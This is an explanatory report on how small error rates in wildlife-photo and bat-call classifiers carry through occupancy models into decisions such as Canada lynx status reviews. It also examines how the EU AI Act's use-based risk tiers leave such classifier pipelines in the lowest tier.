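# How errors in low-risk AI classifiers reach high-stakes decisions

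## Classifiers, decision pipelines and risk tiers

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input, such as a photo, a sound clip or one square of a satellite map, to one of a set of classes. Many AI systems do nothing else, and people who rate AI by its dangers usually put them near the bottom of the scale. A risk tier is a legal or policy category that determines which duties apply to an AI system, and a program that tells deer from elk normally falls in the tier with the fewest duties. Yet public agencies use the output of such programs, after several more processing steps, to decide whether a species keeps its legal protection or how many animals hunters may take. A decision pipeline is the whole chain from raw data through labels and estimates to a decision. Ecologists also use the term "data-to-decision pipelines", for example in *Artificial intelligence and decision support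 in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Earlier steps in a pipeline are called upstream and later ones downstream, and an upstream mistake can carry through to the steps that follow.

### From a photograph to a protected species

Monitoring of the Canada lynx in Washington State is an example of such a chain. It starts with cameras strapped to trees, which take a burst of pictures over a few seconds when a warm body moves past. Washington State University researchers set out 650 of these cameras and collected more than two million images, according to the university's *Canada lynx disappearing from Washington state*.

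Next, a person or a model has to name the animal in each picture. Google's SpeciesNet is a classifier built for this job. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) describes how it works with a detector, a second model that finds the images, and the parts of images, that contain an animal. SpeciesNet then picks a label from 2,498 categories and gives it a confidence score.

To learn where lynx live from labelled photos, ecologists estimate occupancy, the share of surveyed sites that a species uses. A site with a lynx photo counts as used, but at a site without one, the animal may be absent or the camera may have missed it. An occupancy model estimates how often cameras miss lynx by dividing the season into repeated periods and measuring how regularly lynx appear at the sites where they were photographed at least once. Suppose a camera at a used site has a 0.2 probability of photographing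 a lynx in any given week. The chance that it photographs none in ten weeks is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so the model raises its occupancy estimate to account for missing roughly that share of the used sites. The ordinary version of the model does not correct for false detections, because it treats every photo labelled "lynx" as proof that a lynx was there.

The Washington researchers detected lynx in 29 of 175 monitored areas and estimated that the animal occupies only about 20 percent of its potential habitat in the state. They also modeled how occupancy relates to climate, fire and distance from lynx populations in Canada, which lets them map where the species can live now and in the future.

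The chain ends in decisions about how to protect the lynx. Washington has listed the species as endangered since 2016. In April 2026 the state's wildlife department gave notice of a status review that could lead to a recommendation to keep, raise or lower that listing (Washington State Register, *WSR 26-09-145*, 2026). The draft recommended keeping it (The Spokesman-Review, *WDFW seeks public input on draft status review for Canada lynx*), and the state's wildlife commission approved the review in June (Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife, *Washington Fish and Wildlife Commission meets in Olympia*, 2026). Separately, in July 2026 the US Fish and Wildlife Service redrew the lynx's federally protected habitat, adding areas in Colorado and removing all of it in the Yellowstone region (Stevenson, *Fish and Wildlife Service slashes Canada lynx habitat out West*, 2026). *Will lynx lose their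 edge*, which reports the Washington survey, describes its results as relevant to the debate over taking the lynx off the federal list.

Student volunteers sorted the photos from the Washington survey, so the lynx rulings of 2026 illustrate the kind of decision that stands at the end of such a chain but are not cases of an AI error causing harm. Researchers have already begun to replace human sorters with AI. Ferguson's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* describes how a team from the same university and Google ran camera-trap photos from Washington, Montana and Guatemala through SpeciesNet with no human review and built occupancy models on the results. The software is attractive because it needs only a few days for sorting that took six or seven months by hand, and sometimes a year.

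Idaho has had software in a government pipeline for longer. Idaho Fish and Game's *Camera based estimation of statewide wolf abundance in Idaho* (2022) covers about ten million summer images from more than 500 cameras. An image-recognition program from Microsoft picked out the pictures with an animal in them, and trained staff then identified the animal. A statistical model used those labels to estimate the number of wolves in the state, based on how much ground has to be sampled at a given moment before a wolf appears. Idaho Fish and Game's *Wolf Population Estimation* (2025) shows that the department presented the estimates to the state's wildlife commission in July 2025 and compared the trend with the objectives of the state's wolf plan. Having people check the labels is mostly reassuring, but they can only correct errors in the pictures that reach them. If the program sets a picture of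 a wolf aside as empty, no one will see that wolf unless someone also checks a sample of the discarded pictures.

### Scores, errors and a small confusion matrix

The number that comes with a label is its confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Sharma and Zhao (2026), in *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, ran the model on 13 Queensland photos filed in Australia's national biodiversity database as feral cats or feral pigs. Its first guess was wild boar (the same species as the feral pig) for ten of the photos, with scores from 0.40 to 0.99. For another photo it was the large-antlered muntjac, a deer that does not live in Australia, at 0.21, and for another the domestic dog, at 0.44. In those two cases the software gave a broader label instead, "artiodactyla order" for the muntjac guess and "mammal" for the dog guess. Sharma and Zhao advise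 treating scores above 0.9 as probably reliable, looking at the photo when the score is between 0.6 and 0.9, and being careful with anything lower.

A score of 0.93 means that the model puts 93 percent of its probability on that label. The share of labels with this score that are correct may differ, and someone has to measure it by comparing labels with known answers, ideally on photos from the place where the model is used.

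Users often pick a cutoff and discard every label that scores below it. In the Queensland run, a cutoff of 0.9 would discard four of the ten boar labels. A false positive is an input that the classifier puts in the wrong class, such as a bobcat labelled "lynx". A false negative is a member of a class that the classifier misses, such as a lynx labelled "bobcat" or an image wrongly marked as empty. Raising the cutoff generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

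To count these errors, people compare the classifier's labels with the correct answers in a table called a confusion matrix. The one below uses invented numbers for 10,000 animal photos, 100 of which show a lynx.

| | Photo shows a lynx | Photo shows another animal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label: lynx | 90 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 189 |
| Classifier's label: another animal | 10 (false negatives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,811 |
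| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from it:

- **Recall** (also called sensitivity) is the share of true cases that the classifier finds: 90 out of 100, or 90 percent.
- **Specificity** is the share of inputs outside the class that the classifier correctly leaves out: 9,801 out of 9,900, or 99 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of inputs labelled as the class that really belong to it: 90 out of 189, or about 48 percent.
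- **Prevalence** is how common the class really is among the inputs: 100 out of 10,000, or 1 percent.

More than half of the photos labeled "lynx" show something else because other animals so outnumber lynx, even though the classifier mislabels only one in a hundred of them. Where lynx make up 20 percent of the photos, the same classifier, with the same recall and specificity, would find 1,800 of 2,000 lynx and add just 80 false ones, for a precision of about 96 percent. Precision measured where a species is common is therefore a poor guide to precision where it is rare, and rare species are the ones that agencies hold status reviews about.

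Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, hides the problem. It is 98.9 percent in the table, but a useless program that never gives the label "lynx" would score 99.0 percent. This is one reason Ammar and colleagues want developers to report precision and recall, which show the trade-off between the two errors.

The two errors also do different harm. False positives make the lynx look more widespread than it is and weaken the case for protecting it. False negatives make it look scarcer, which could keep restrictions on land that doesn't need them. Which is worse depends on the decision, and the person who sets the cutoff may know nothing about that decision. In the British Bat Survey, volunteers record bat calls at night, software called BatDetect2 identifies the species, and the results feed national population trends and conservation assessments. Ammar and colleagues report that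 the survey's organisers deliberately set the software to favour recall and have experts remove false positives afterwards.

### Why people call these systems low-risk

Wildlife classifiers are rated low-risk for good reasons. They don't judge people, so nobody loses a job, a loan or their liberty because of a label. They don't control machines, so they can't cause a collision. Each single error is also trivial. If SpeciesNet mistakes a dog for a lynx at one camera in Washington, the raw count of areas with lynx rises by at most one, from 29 to 30. Often a person checks the labels too. Idaho's wildlife department uses SpeciesNet as a first pass before human verification, and Sharma and Zhao state that the output is a first-pass label, not a definitive identification.

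*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) compares an image classifier that helps diagnose melanoma, a skin cancer, with one that identifies Lego bricks. The technology may be much the same, but the melanoma classifier's mistakes can be fatal. Intuitively, a program that sorts photos of wild cats has a risk close to that of the Lego classifier.

All of these reasons concern the classifier by itself or one label at a time. An agency that reviews a species instead looks at an estimate that may rest on millions of labels, and small error rates have different effects at that scale.

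### Two claims about where the risk lies

One claim is that risk tiers based on use account for the risk, so regulators should ask what a system is for, place medical diagnosis in a high tier and animal photos in a low one, and spend their effort accordingly. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bases its tiers on intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies for the system. One advantage of this approach is that the purpose is known before anyone deploys the system. Another is that a small company can work out its duties without predicting everything its customers might do. If a customer later puts the system to a more dangerous use, a use-based rule can treat that as a new use and give it a higher tier.

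The other claim is that the risk depends on what later steps do with the output. Tan and colleagues also give an example of this, an automated essay scorer that is slightly inaccurate. Its errors hardly matter when it gives feedback on ungraded homework, but the same errors can keep a student out of a university when it marks a national exam. They also mention a system that adjusts fishing quotas, where prediction errors could lead to overfishing.

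Tan and colleagues see no conflict between these points and list both the purpose and the consequences as factors in a system's risk. Whether the two claims differ in practice depends on how many of the downstream decisions count as part of a system's "use". The essay scorer's use includes the national exam, because the buyer knows the software will mark it. SpeciesNet's case is much less clear. Google released it for anyone to download and adapt, and Birch and Morris name research groups, private companies and government wildlife and transport agencies among its users. All of them use it to identify animals in camera-trap photos. That description fits both a student project and a survey that feeds a status review, so a tier based on it will treat them alike. "Use" could be defined to include the status review, which would make the two claims nearly equivalent, but somebody would have to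 know about the review, and the provider often will not.

Part of this question is empirical. A risk tier that ignores the later steps loses little if errors mostly disappear between the label and the decision. But if errors persist or grow, and sometimes change what an agency does, the provider's stated purpose is a poor guide to the harm. The answer may also differ between pipelines, in which case any single tier for "species identification" would be wrong for some of them.

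Measuring how a classifier's errors affect later decisions requires a field where someone knows the right label for each input and can rerun the later steps with it. Much of the evidence comes from ecology, which is unusually well suited to this. People sorted wildlife photos by hand for years before software could, and Wildlife Insights, the online platform where SpeciesNet began, holds about 200 million images with human-verified labels. Researchers can therefore build one model of a species' distribution from the AI's labels and another from expert labels of the same photos, then compare the two. *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (The Applied Ecologist, 2026) summarises this design. Few other fields allow such a comparison. A bank that turns down a loan applicant, for example, never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. Experts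 also make mistakes, particularly with blurred pictures and closely related species, so these comparisons measure how far the software departs from the experts, which may differ somewhat from how far it departs from the truth.

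## How the EU AI Act assigns a classifier to a risk tier

The EU's AI Act defines a use through a fixed series of tests, and that definition determines how much a risk tier based on use leaves out. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts this binding law with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide to the law, shows four tiers: prohibited systems, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. The Act hardly regulates the last group, which is what people usually mean by low-risk AI. The tier matters most to the provider, the person or organisation that develops a system and releases it under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and state the system's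 accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider in the lowest tier does not have to state accuracy, and has to do little more than help its staff learn about AI.

The main guide to the tests is the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published on 19 May 2026.

### The tests in order

The Act applies only to AI systems, which Article 3 defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence their surroundings. A trained classifier qualifies, but the later steps that use its output may not. The European Commission points out that not every automated decision-making system meets the definition, so a payment formula or perhaps an occupancy model could fall outside the Act even when it passes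 on a classifier's errors.

The next step is to identify the classifier's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for this purpose is the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers make the assessment before release. The Act treats use outside the stated purpose separately, as misuse, even if the provider could have foreseen it.

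Vague wording doesn't keep a system in a low tier. If the provider presents a system as suitable for all sorts of contexts and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk ones, the European Commission counts the high-risk uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly when they are feasible and the provider could foresee them. Excluding such uses in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising promotes them. This rule has little effect on a wildlife classifier, because broad marketing only adds uses that the Act already treats as high-risk, and wildlife surveys are not among them.

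A system can then reach the high-risk tier by two routes. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product. The melanoma classifier that Tan and colleagues compared with a Lego sorter could enter the tier this way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, and convenience features do not count. For example, software that stops a harvester in front of a person has a safety function, but software that counts lynx in last summer's photos does not.

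The other route, in Article 6(2), relies on Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The system's purpose has to include one of these specific uses, such as evaluating whether a person is eligible for a public benefit, and not just fall within one of the areas.

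### Exemptions, human review and linked systems

A system with a listed use can still escape the tier. Article 6(3) exempts it if the provider can show that it meets at least one of four conditions. The system has to:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a completed report;
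- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption for preparatory tasks comes closest to describing a classifier in a decision pipeline, since a classifier nearly always runs before anyone decides. The European Commission reads this exemption narrowly. The output has to be a general input with very little impact on the assessment that follows, as when software indexes or links files. Software that evaluates the case or recommends a specific outcome doesn't qualify. Sorting also stops qualifying for the separate exemption for procedural tasks once it involves judgement. A tool in a visa office may file documents under "travel itinerary" or "identity documents", but it doesn't qualify if it ranks them, labels them as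 less useful or hides any. Idaho's photo filter, which sets aside pictures as empty before anyone looks at them, wouldn't qualify as procedural if it handled visa files the same way.

None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. Scoring a shipment by its container number and route isn't either, because the score concerns the goods.

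Adding a human reviewer does not by itself lower the tier. According to the European Commission, whether a system has a listed use depends only on its intended purpose, and human oversight is already a duty for high-risk systems. The reviewer's role can only help show that the software's task is procedural or preparatory. The provider itself judges whether the system is exempt, documents that judgement before release and registers the exempt system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

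Three wildfire tools in the draft show how these rules fit together. The first models how a fire could spread, given the wind, temperature and vegetation. It has no listed use because it is not linked to sending out firefighters. The second interprets weather data to help decide where to station crews in advance. This is a listed use, but the tool is exempt as preparatory because analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm its output. The third predicts the fire's path and clearly recommends how to allocate staff. It is high-risk, even though people still make the decision. All three could run on the same prediction model. For listed uses, then, the tier depends partly on how close the output is to the decision, and so partly on the system's place in the pipeline. But it is hard to tell exactly where advice on stationing crews becomes a clear recommendation.

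The draft also contains a rule against splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. When several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the European Commission treats them as a single system. A part that would be exempt by itself then loses its exemption, unless it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing that would materially influence the examination of an individual case. The law firm Freshfields notes that the rule also applies to AI agents.

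### When the rules apply

No high-risk duties apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Systems on the market before the high-risk rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Commission writes that those meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This deadline matters for classifiers because agencies tend to keep software for a long time.

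The guidelines still seem to be a draft. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, finds no formal timetable for adoption, while the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, expects adoption by the end of 2026. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The rules on broad marketing and linked systems are therefore the Commission's reading of the law and could still change.

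### Four classifiers

Suppose a European wildlife agency uses SpeciesNet, which identifies species in camera-trap images, to find Eurasian lynx. The software isn't a safety component, and Annex III lists no use resembling animal identification, so it is in the lowest tier. It needs no exemption from the high-risk tier, so nobody has to document or register anything. SpeciesNet is probably outside the Act, because the Act excludes free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties.

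A wildlife camera detector that only registers a person's presence does not identify them, so it falls outside the Act's biometric uses. Comparing faces or gaits with a database of known poachers would be remote biometric identification, which is high-risk where the law allows it.

The result is the same for a bat-call identifier. Bat calls are not biometric data, since the Act reserves that term for people. If a planning authority refuses a landowner a building permit because the software found a protected bat on the site, the decision concerns one person and could cost them a lot of money, but building permits are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Lawmakers apparently knew of this type of case. In a passage on bias in AI systems that are not high-risk, the European Union gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and licences, and acknowledges that their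 biases can restrict people's rights.

It is unclear whether a crop-type classifier used for farm payments is high-risk. A paying agency uses satellite images to check whether a field holds the crop that the farmer declared, and it can cut the payment if it doesn't. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether natural persons are eligible for essential public assistance benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Cutting a payment counts as reducing it, but it is less certain that a farm payment is an essential public assistance benefit, or that a crop label evaluates a person.

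The European Commission describes these benefits as ones that people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. Recipients typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authority. The Commission's illustrative list of examples includes healthcare, unemployment benefits and housing support, but not farm payments. Tax relief does not count, even when it helps people financially. A smallholder who lives on a farm payment could argue that it fits this description, and the agency could reply that it is support for a business.

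Many farmers are sole traders, whom the Commission treats as natural persons. But its draft gives the example of a credit score for the owner of a small unincorporated business, which does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. This example favours the agency, because a crop label is data about a field. Point 5(a) does not cover claims by farming companies, but a system that evaluates both individuals and companies is covered because of the individuals.

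The classifier probably stays out of the high-risk tier, but a court could reasonably decide otherwise. If it did, the provider would struggle to find an exemption. The draft rates a system that only flags possible irregularities in benefit claims as high-risk, even though a case handler then investigates, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Flagging a field as having the wrong crop can affect a farmer's claim in much the same way.

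**A document sorter in a benefits office.** Of the four, only this one has a clear connection to a listed use. A sorter that files scanned letters as "payslip" or "medical certificate" supports the evaluation of benefit claims, but it is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must still document and register it, which is more paperwork than the Act requires for software that informs a decision on an endangered species.

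Small changes to the job of a classifier that sorts claim documents would change how the Act treats it. If it only recommends which office should handle a claim, the European Commission places it outside the list of high-risk uses altogether. If it flags claims for suspected fraud, it is high-risk. If it passes its files straight to an AI system that scores eligibility, the rule on linked systems may bring it back into the high-risk tier, because a medical certificate in the wrong folder could change the score.

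| Classifier | Listed use? | Likely tier | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap species sorter | No | Lowest, or outside the Act | Little, unless it identifies people |
| Bat-call identifier | No | Lowest, or outside the Act | Little, even when a permit depends on it |
| Crop-type classifier for farm payments | Possibly, under point 5(a) | Probably lowest | Whether the payment is an essential benefit, and whether the label evaluates a person |
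| Document sorter in a benefits office | Yes, under point 5(a) | Exempt, with registration | Whether it forms one system with software that scores claims |

### What the list leaves out for conservation

Article 1 includes environmental protection among the Act's aims, next to democracy and the rule of law, but that aim has very little effect on classification. A use belongs on the high-risk list if it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and none of the list's eight areas concerns nature, land or fisheries. The European Commission's summary of the Act's aims at the start of its draft mentions democracy and the rule of law but not the environment.

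Some of the draft's examples are close to conservation but fall outside the listed law-enforcement uses. Customs software that flags shipments for possible breaches of environmental, plant or animal-health rules is outside them as long as officers use it for administrative checks and not to detect crimes. Software that maps risks by area without profiling individuals is also outside them. Much environmental classification is similar, since it concerns goods or places.

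Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but the conditions make this difficult for conservation. A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk to health and safety, or its adverse impact on fundamental rights, must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The criteria for assessing risk mostly concern people, such as how many the system could harm, how much they depend on the outcome and whether it can be reversed. The irreversibility of an extinction would count heavily, but the other criteria are much easier to apply to people than to wildlife.

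The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains an article on environmental protection, and the Act's preamble makes this relevant to how severe a harm is. This could support an argument about severity, but the Act would still have no high-risk area that covers species or fish stocks. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can add one by amending the Act. Farm payments have a better chance of being covered, because the Commission could try to add them to the existing area of essential services and benefits.

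Even if conservation were on the list, the rule on linked systems would fit it badly, because the rule depends on an "individual decision", which the draft does not define. The draft's nearest example is the examination of an application for public benefits. Permission to clear a particular piece of forest looks like an individual decision. Decisions about whether a species keeps its legal protection, or how much fish a fleet may land, seem more like general rules, even though they burden particular landowners and crews. The final guidelines could drop the restriction to individual decisions, because the word "individual" comes from the Commission and Article 6(3) refers only to the outcome of decision-making.

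There is a reasonable case for leaving conservation out of the high-risk tier. The Act mainly concerns harm to people, and environmental law already governs decisions about species and habitats. The high-risk duties would also fall on university groups and volunteer projects that may not have the staff to carry them out. But environmental law mostly binds the authority that makes the final decision, and generally does little to make a classifier's developers publish its error rates.

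### When a user changes the purpose

A system's tier can change after release. Under Article 25, a user or other third party that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one.

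Under the Act, an organisation that adapts a low-risk classifier for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This rule covers many uses that the original provider can't foresee. A benefits office takes on this role when it reconfigures its document sorter to rank claims by suspicion of fraud. A paying agency that adapts a free land-cover classifier to check farm payments would too, if those payments count as essential benefits.

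Article 25 has no effect, however, when the new purpose isn't high-risk under Article 6. A wildlife agency could use a sorter built for hobby photographers in a status review that decides a species' protection, and it would take on no new duties despite completely changing the sorter's purpose.

It's also uncertain how the Act applies when an organisation receives only the results. If a contractor runs the photos through SpeciesNet and sends the agency a table of occupancy estimates, the agency never operates the AI system. The contractor does, but uses it for its intended purpose of identifying animals. The same problem could arise with a listed use if one company sells labels and another bases decisions on them. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of these questions.

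### Low-risk parts in a high-risk pipeline

One criticism of use-based tiers is that a model rated low-risk by itself can be high-risk as part of a pipeline. Every organisation in the pipeline could rate its own part correctly without anyone rating the pipeline as a whole.

The rule on linked systems deals well with errors passed from low-risk classifiers in some pipelines. Suppose a benefits office buys a document sorter, a tool that summarises medical reports and a program that scores eligibility, all set up to work together. The sorter and the summariser would each be exempt on their own. Together with the scoring program they form one high-risk system, so the provider has to account for the accuracy of the whole and manage errors that start in the sorter.

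The draft gives a different answer for a bank that uses one AI model to estimate losses for its capital requirements and feeds the result into another that scores loan applicants. The European Commission treats only the scoring system as high-risk, even though errors in the loss model can affect the scores. This is hard to reconcile with the rule on joint outputs. Perhaps the difference is that the loss model has its own purpose, whereas a module made only for the scorer does not. On that reading, a general species classifier or land-cover map would also fall outside the high-risk tier, because it has many other uses. The Commission leaves it to case-by-case assessment whether there are one or two systems, and a provider could cite either passage in its favour.

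The Act still partly addresses the upstream model's errors. The provider of the scoring system must declare the system's accuracy, and a user who controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Upstream errors should show up when someone tests the final scores against real outcomes. For loans, that test is incomplete because it can't cover applicants the bank rejected.

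A pipeline like the one for the lynx falls outside the rule because a status review is not a listed use and the decision concerns a whole species. The occupancy model between the photos and the decision may not be an AI system either, in which case the rule has no second system to link the classifier to. The Act would therefore leave the classifier in the lowest tier regardless of its error rate.

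## How small error rates become large errors in an estimate

A classifier that is wrong a few times in a hundred can make an estimate, such as the share of photos that show a species, three times too high. Most of the arithmetic behind this comes from epidemiology, because medical tests make the same two kinds of error as classifiers.

### The rate that a classifier reports

The observed rate of a class is the share of inputs that the classifier puts in it. It has two parts. The true members that the classifier finds make up prevalence × recall, and the non-members that it wrongly includes make up (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). Therefore:

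observed rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 2 percent of a survey's photos show a lynx, and the classifier has a recall of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Correctly labelled lynx make up 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8 percent of all photos. Other animals labelled "lynx" make up 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9 percent. The observed rate is therefore 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate.

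False positives dominate because, as in the earlier confusion matrix, other animals far outnumber lynx. As lynx become rarer, the number of correct lynx labels falls towards zero, while the number of false ones rises slightly. The table shows this for the same classifier, as percentages of all photos.

| True prevalence | Lynx correctly labelled | Other animals labelled "lynx" | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
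| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 5.85 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 33.3 | 30.0 | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| 60 | 54.0 | 2.0 | 56.0 |

The observed rate is exactly right when a third of the photos show lynx, because the missed lynx and the false detections cancel out. A test on photos with about that share of lynx would therefore make the total look almost perfect. When more than a third of the photos show lynx, the classifier undercounts.

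These errors also distort trends. If lynx fall from 2 percent of photos to 1 percent, the observed rate drops only from 6.7 to 5.85 percent, a decline of about 13 percent instead of 50 percent.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If someone knows the classifier's recall and specificity, they can work backwards from the observed rate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by rearranging the formula above:

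corrected prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the 5 percent that the classifier would report if there were no lynx. The denominator rescales the result, because each extra point of true prevalence raises the observed rate by only 0.85 points. In the example, (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) is 0.017 / 0.85, or 0.02, which is the true prevalence of 2 percent.

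Machine-learning researchers call the same correction "adjusted count". *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) contrasts it with simply counting the labels, which generally gives a biased result.

The correction fails if the classifier labels other animals "lynx" at the same rate as it labels lynx, because the denominator is then zero and the labels contain no information about prevalence. The result can also be negative. An observed rate of 4 percent with a supposed specificity of 95 percent gives −1.2 percent, because a classifier with that specificity should produce an observed rate of at least about 5 percent. Either the observed rate was low by chance in a small sample or the specificity is wrong.

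An error in the assumed specificity is more dangerous when the corrected estimate looks plausible. Suppose specificity falls from 95 to 93 percent, perhaps because a new camera model takes blurrier pictures, and nobody notices. The observed rate rises to 8.7 percent. Correcting it with the old 95 percent gives a prevalence of 4.3 percent, so lynx seem to have more than doubled when their true prevalence hasn't changed. For an animal in 40 percent of the photos, the same drop would move the corrected estimate only to 41.4 percent.

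People estimate a classifier's error rates from a verified subsample, a set of inputs that experts check. In a survey in East Africa described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV. A separate validation study put the test's recall at 94.1 percent and its specificity at 96.9 percent. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4 percent with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to almost 10 percent.

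About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV. The test was wrong about one of them. If it had been right about all 32, the corrected figure would have been 5.7 percent, and if it had been wrong about two, the figure would have been below zero.

Photos without lynx are much easier to get than HIV-negative volunteers, but many are still needed. With 500 checked photos of other animals, the uncertainty in specificity alone would give the lynx estimate a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, more than half of the 2 percent being estimated.

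### How false detections build up at a site

Occupancy estimates are more sensitive to false detections than photo counts are, because a single detection is enough to mark a site as used. If each image from an empty site has probability p of a false detection, the chance of at least one false detection in T images is 1 − (1 − p)^T.

If a classifier has a specificity of 99.9 percent per image, the chance of no false detection in 1,000 images is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or 37 percent. A site without lynx that produces 1,000 images therefore has a 63 percent chance of at least one false detection. If lynx use 10 percent of sites and the classifier detects them at every one of those, the share of sites that appear occupied is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.63, or 67 percent.

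Royle and Link (2006) point out in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors* that apparent occupancy tends towards 100 percent as the number of visits grows. Ecologists survey sites repeatedly to account for missed animals, but each visit is another chance for a false detection.

Royle and Link analysed records from human observers, who made 11 visits to each of 50 stops on a bird survey route. They estimated that observers falsely recorded the Song Sparrow on only 1.9 percent of visits to stops without one. Even so, the ordinary occupancy model estimated that the bird was present at 52 percent of stops, compared with 41 percent for a model that allows for false detections. For the Common Yellowthroat, the false-detection rate was 10.1 percent, and the estimates were 72 percent with the ordinary model and 36 percent with the other. The data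 clearly favoured the model with false detections for three of the five species, but not for the Blue Jay and Gray Catbird.

The ordinary model can increase the error. In one simulation, the species used 60 percent of sites, and observers visited each site five times. They had a 40 percent chance of detecting the species on each visit to an occupied site and a 5 percent chance of a false detection on each visit to an empty one. At those rates, about 64 percent of sites would have at least one detection. The ordinary model estimated that the species used 72 percent of sites, because it counted the false detections as real and then added more sites to account for missed animals.

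False detections can accumulate in the same way in a species list. In *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections*, Saeed, Mikhaylov and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 40 species from a regional pool of 100. They then added false detections at random across the pool, equal to 30 percent of the true ones, which made all 100 species appear to be present.

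### What it costs to demand more evidence

One remedy is to count a site as occupied only after more than one detection. With 1,000 images and an average of one false detection per empty site, requiring three detections instead of one lowers the chance of wrongly counting an empty site as occupied from 63 percent to about 8 percent. Apparent occupancy in the lynx example would fall from 67 to 17 percent if every occupied site still had at least three detections.

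Requiring three detections excludes some occupied sites, mostly those the animal seldom visits. If a lynx appears in five images, a classifier with 90 percent recall finds at least three of them 99 percent of the time. With three images, the figure is 73 percent. With two, the site can pass only if there is also a false detection. The rule therefore loses sites at the edge of the animal's range and in places where numbers are low, which are often the sites that matter most in a status review. The threshold also has to rise for longer surveys, because at 5,000 images per site, an empty site has an 88 percent chance of at least three false detections.

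The other common remedy is to raise the cutoff on the confidence score. In *Divergent responses of native predators to severe wildfire and biological invasion*, Barry, Wood and colleagues (2025) did this for owls in California's Sierra Nevada, using a version of BirdNET, a classifier that identifies birds by sound. They put their hourly false-positive rate into the build-up formula and chose cutoffs that kept the chance of a false detection below 1 percent per week. A typical week had 84 hours of recordings, so this target allows a false detection in only about one hour in 8,400. Even then, an empty site could have up to a 5 percent chance of a false detection over a five-week survey.

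Strict cutoffs left the researchers short of data, so for two of the owl species they accepted predictions with false-positive rates of 15 and 42 percent and checked those predictions by hand. They dropped two other species for lack of detections, though those birds may just have been rare.

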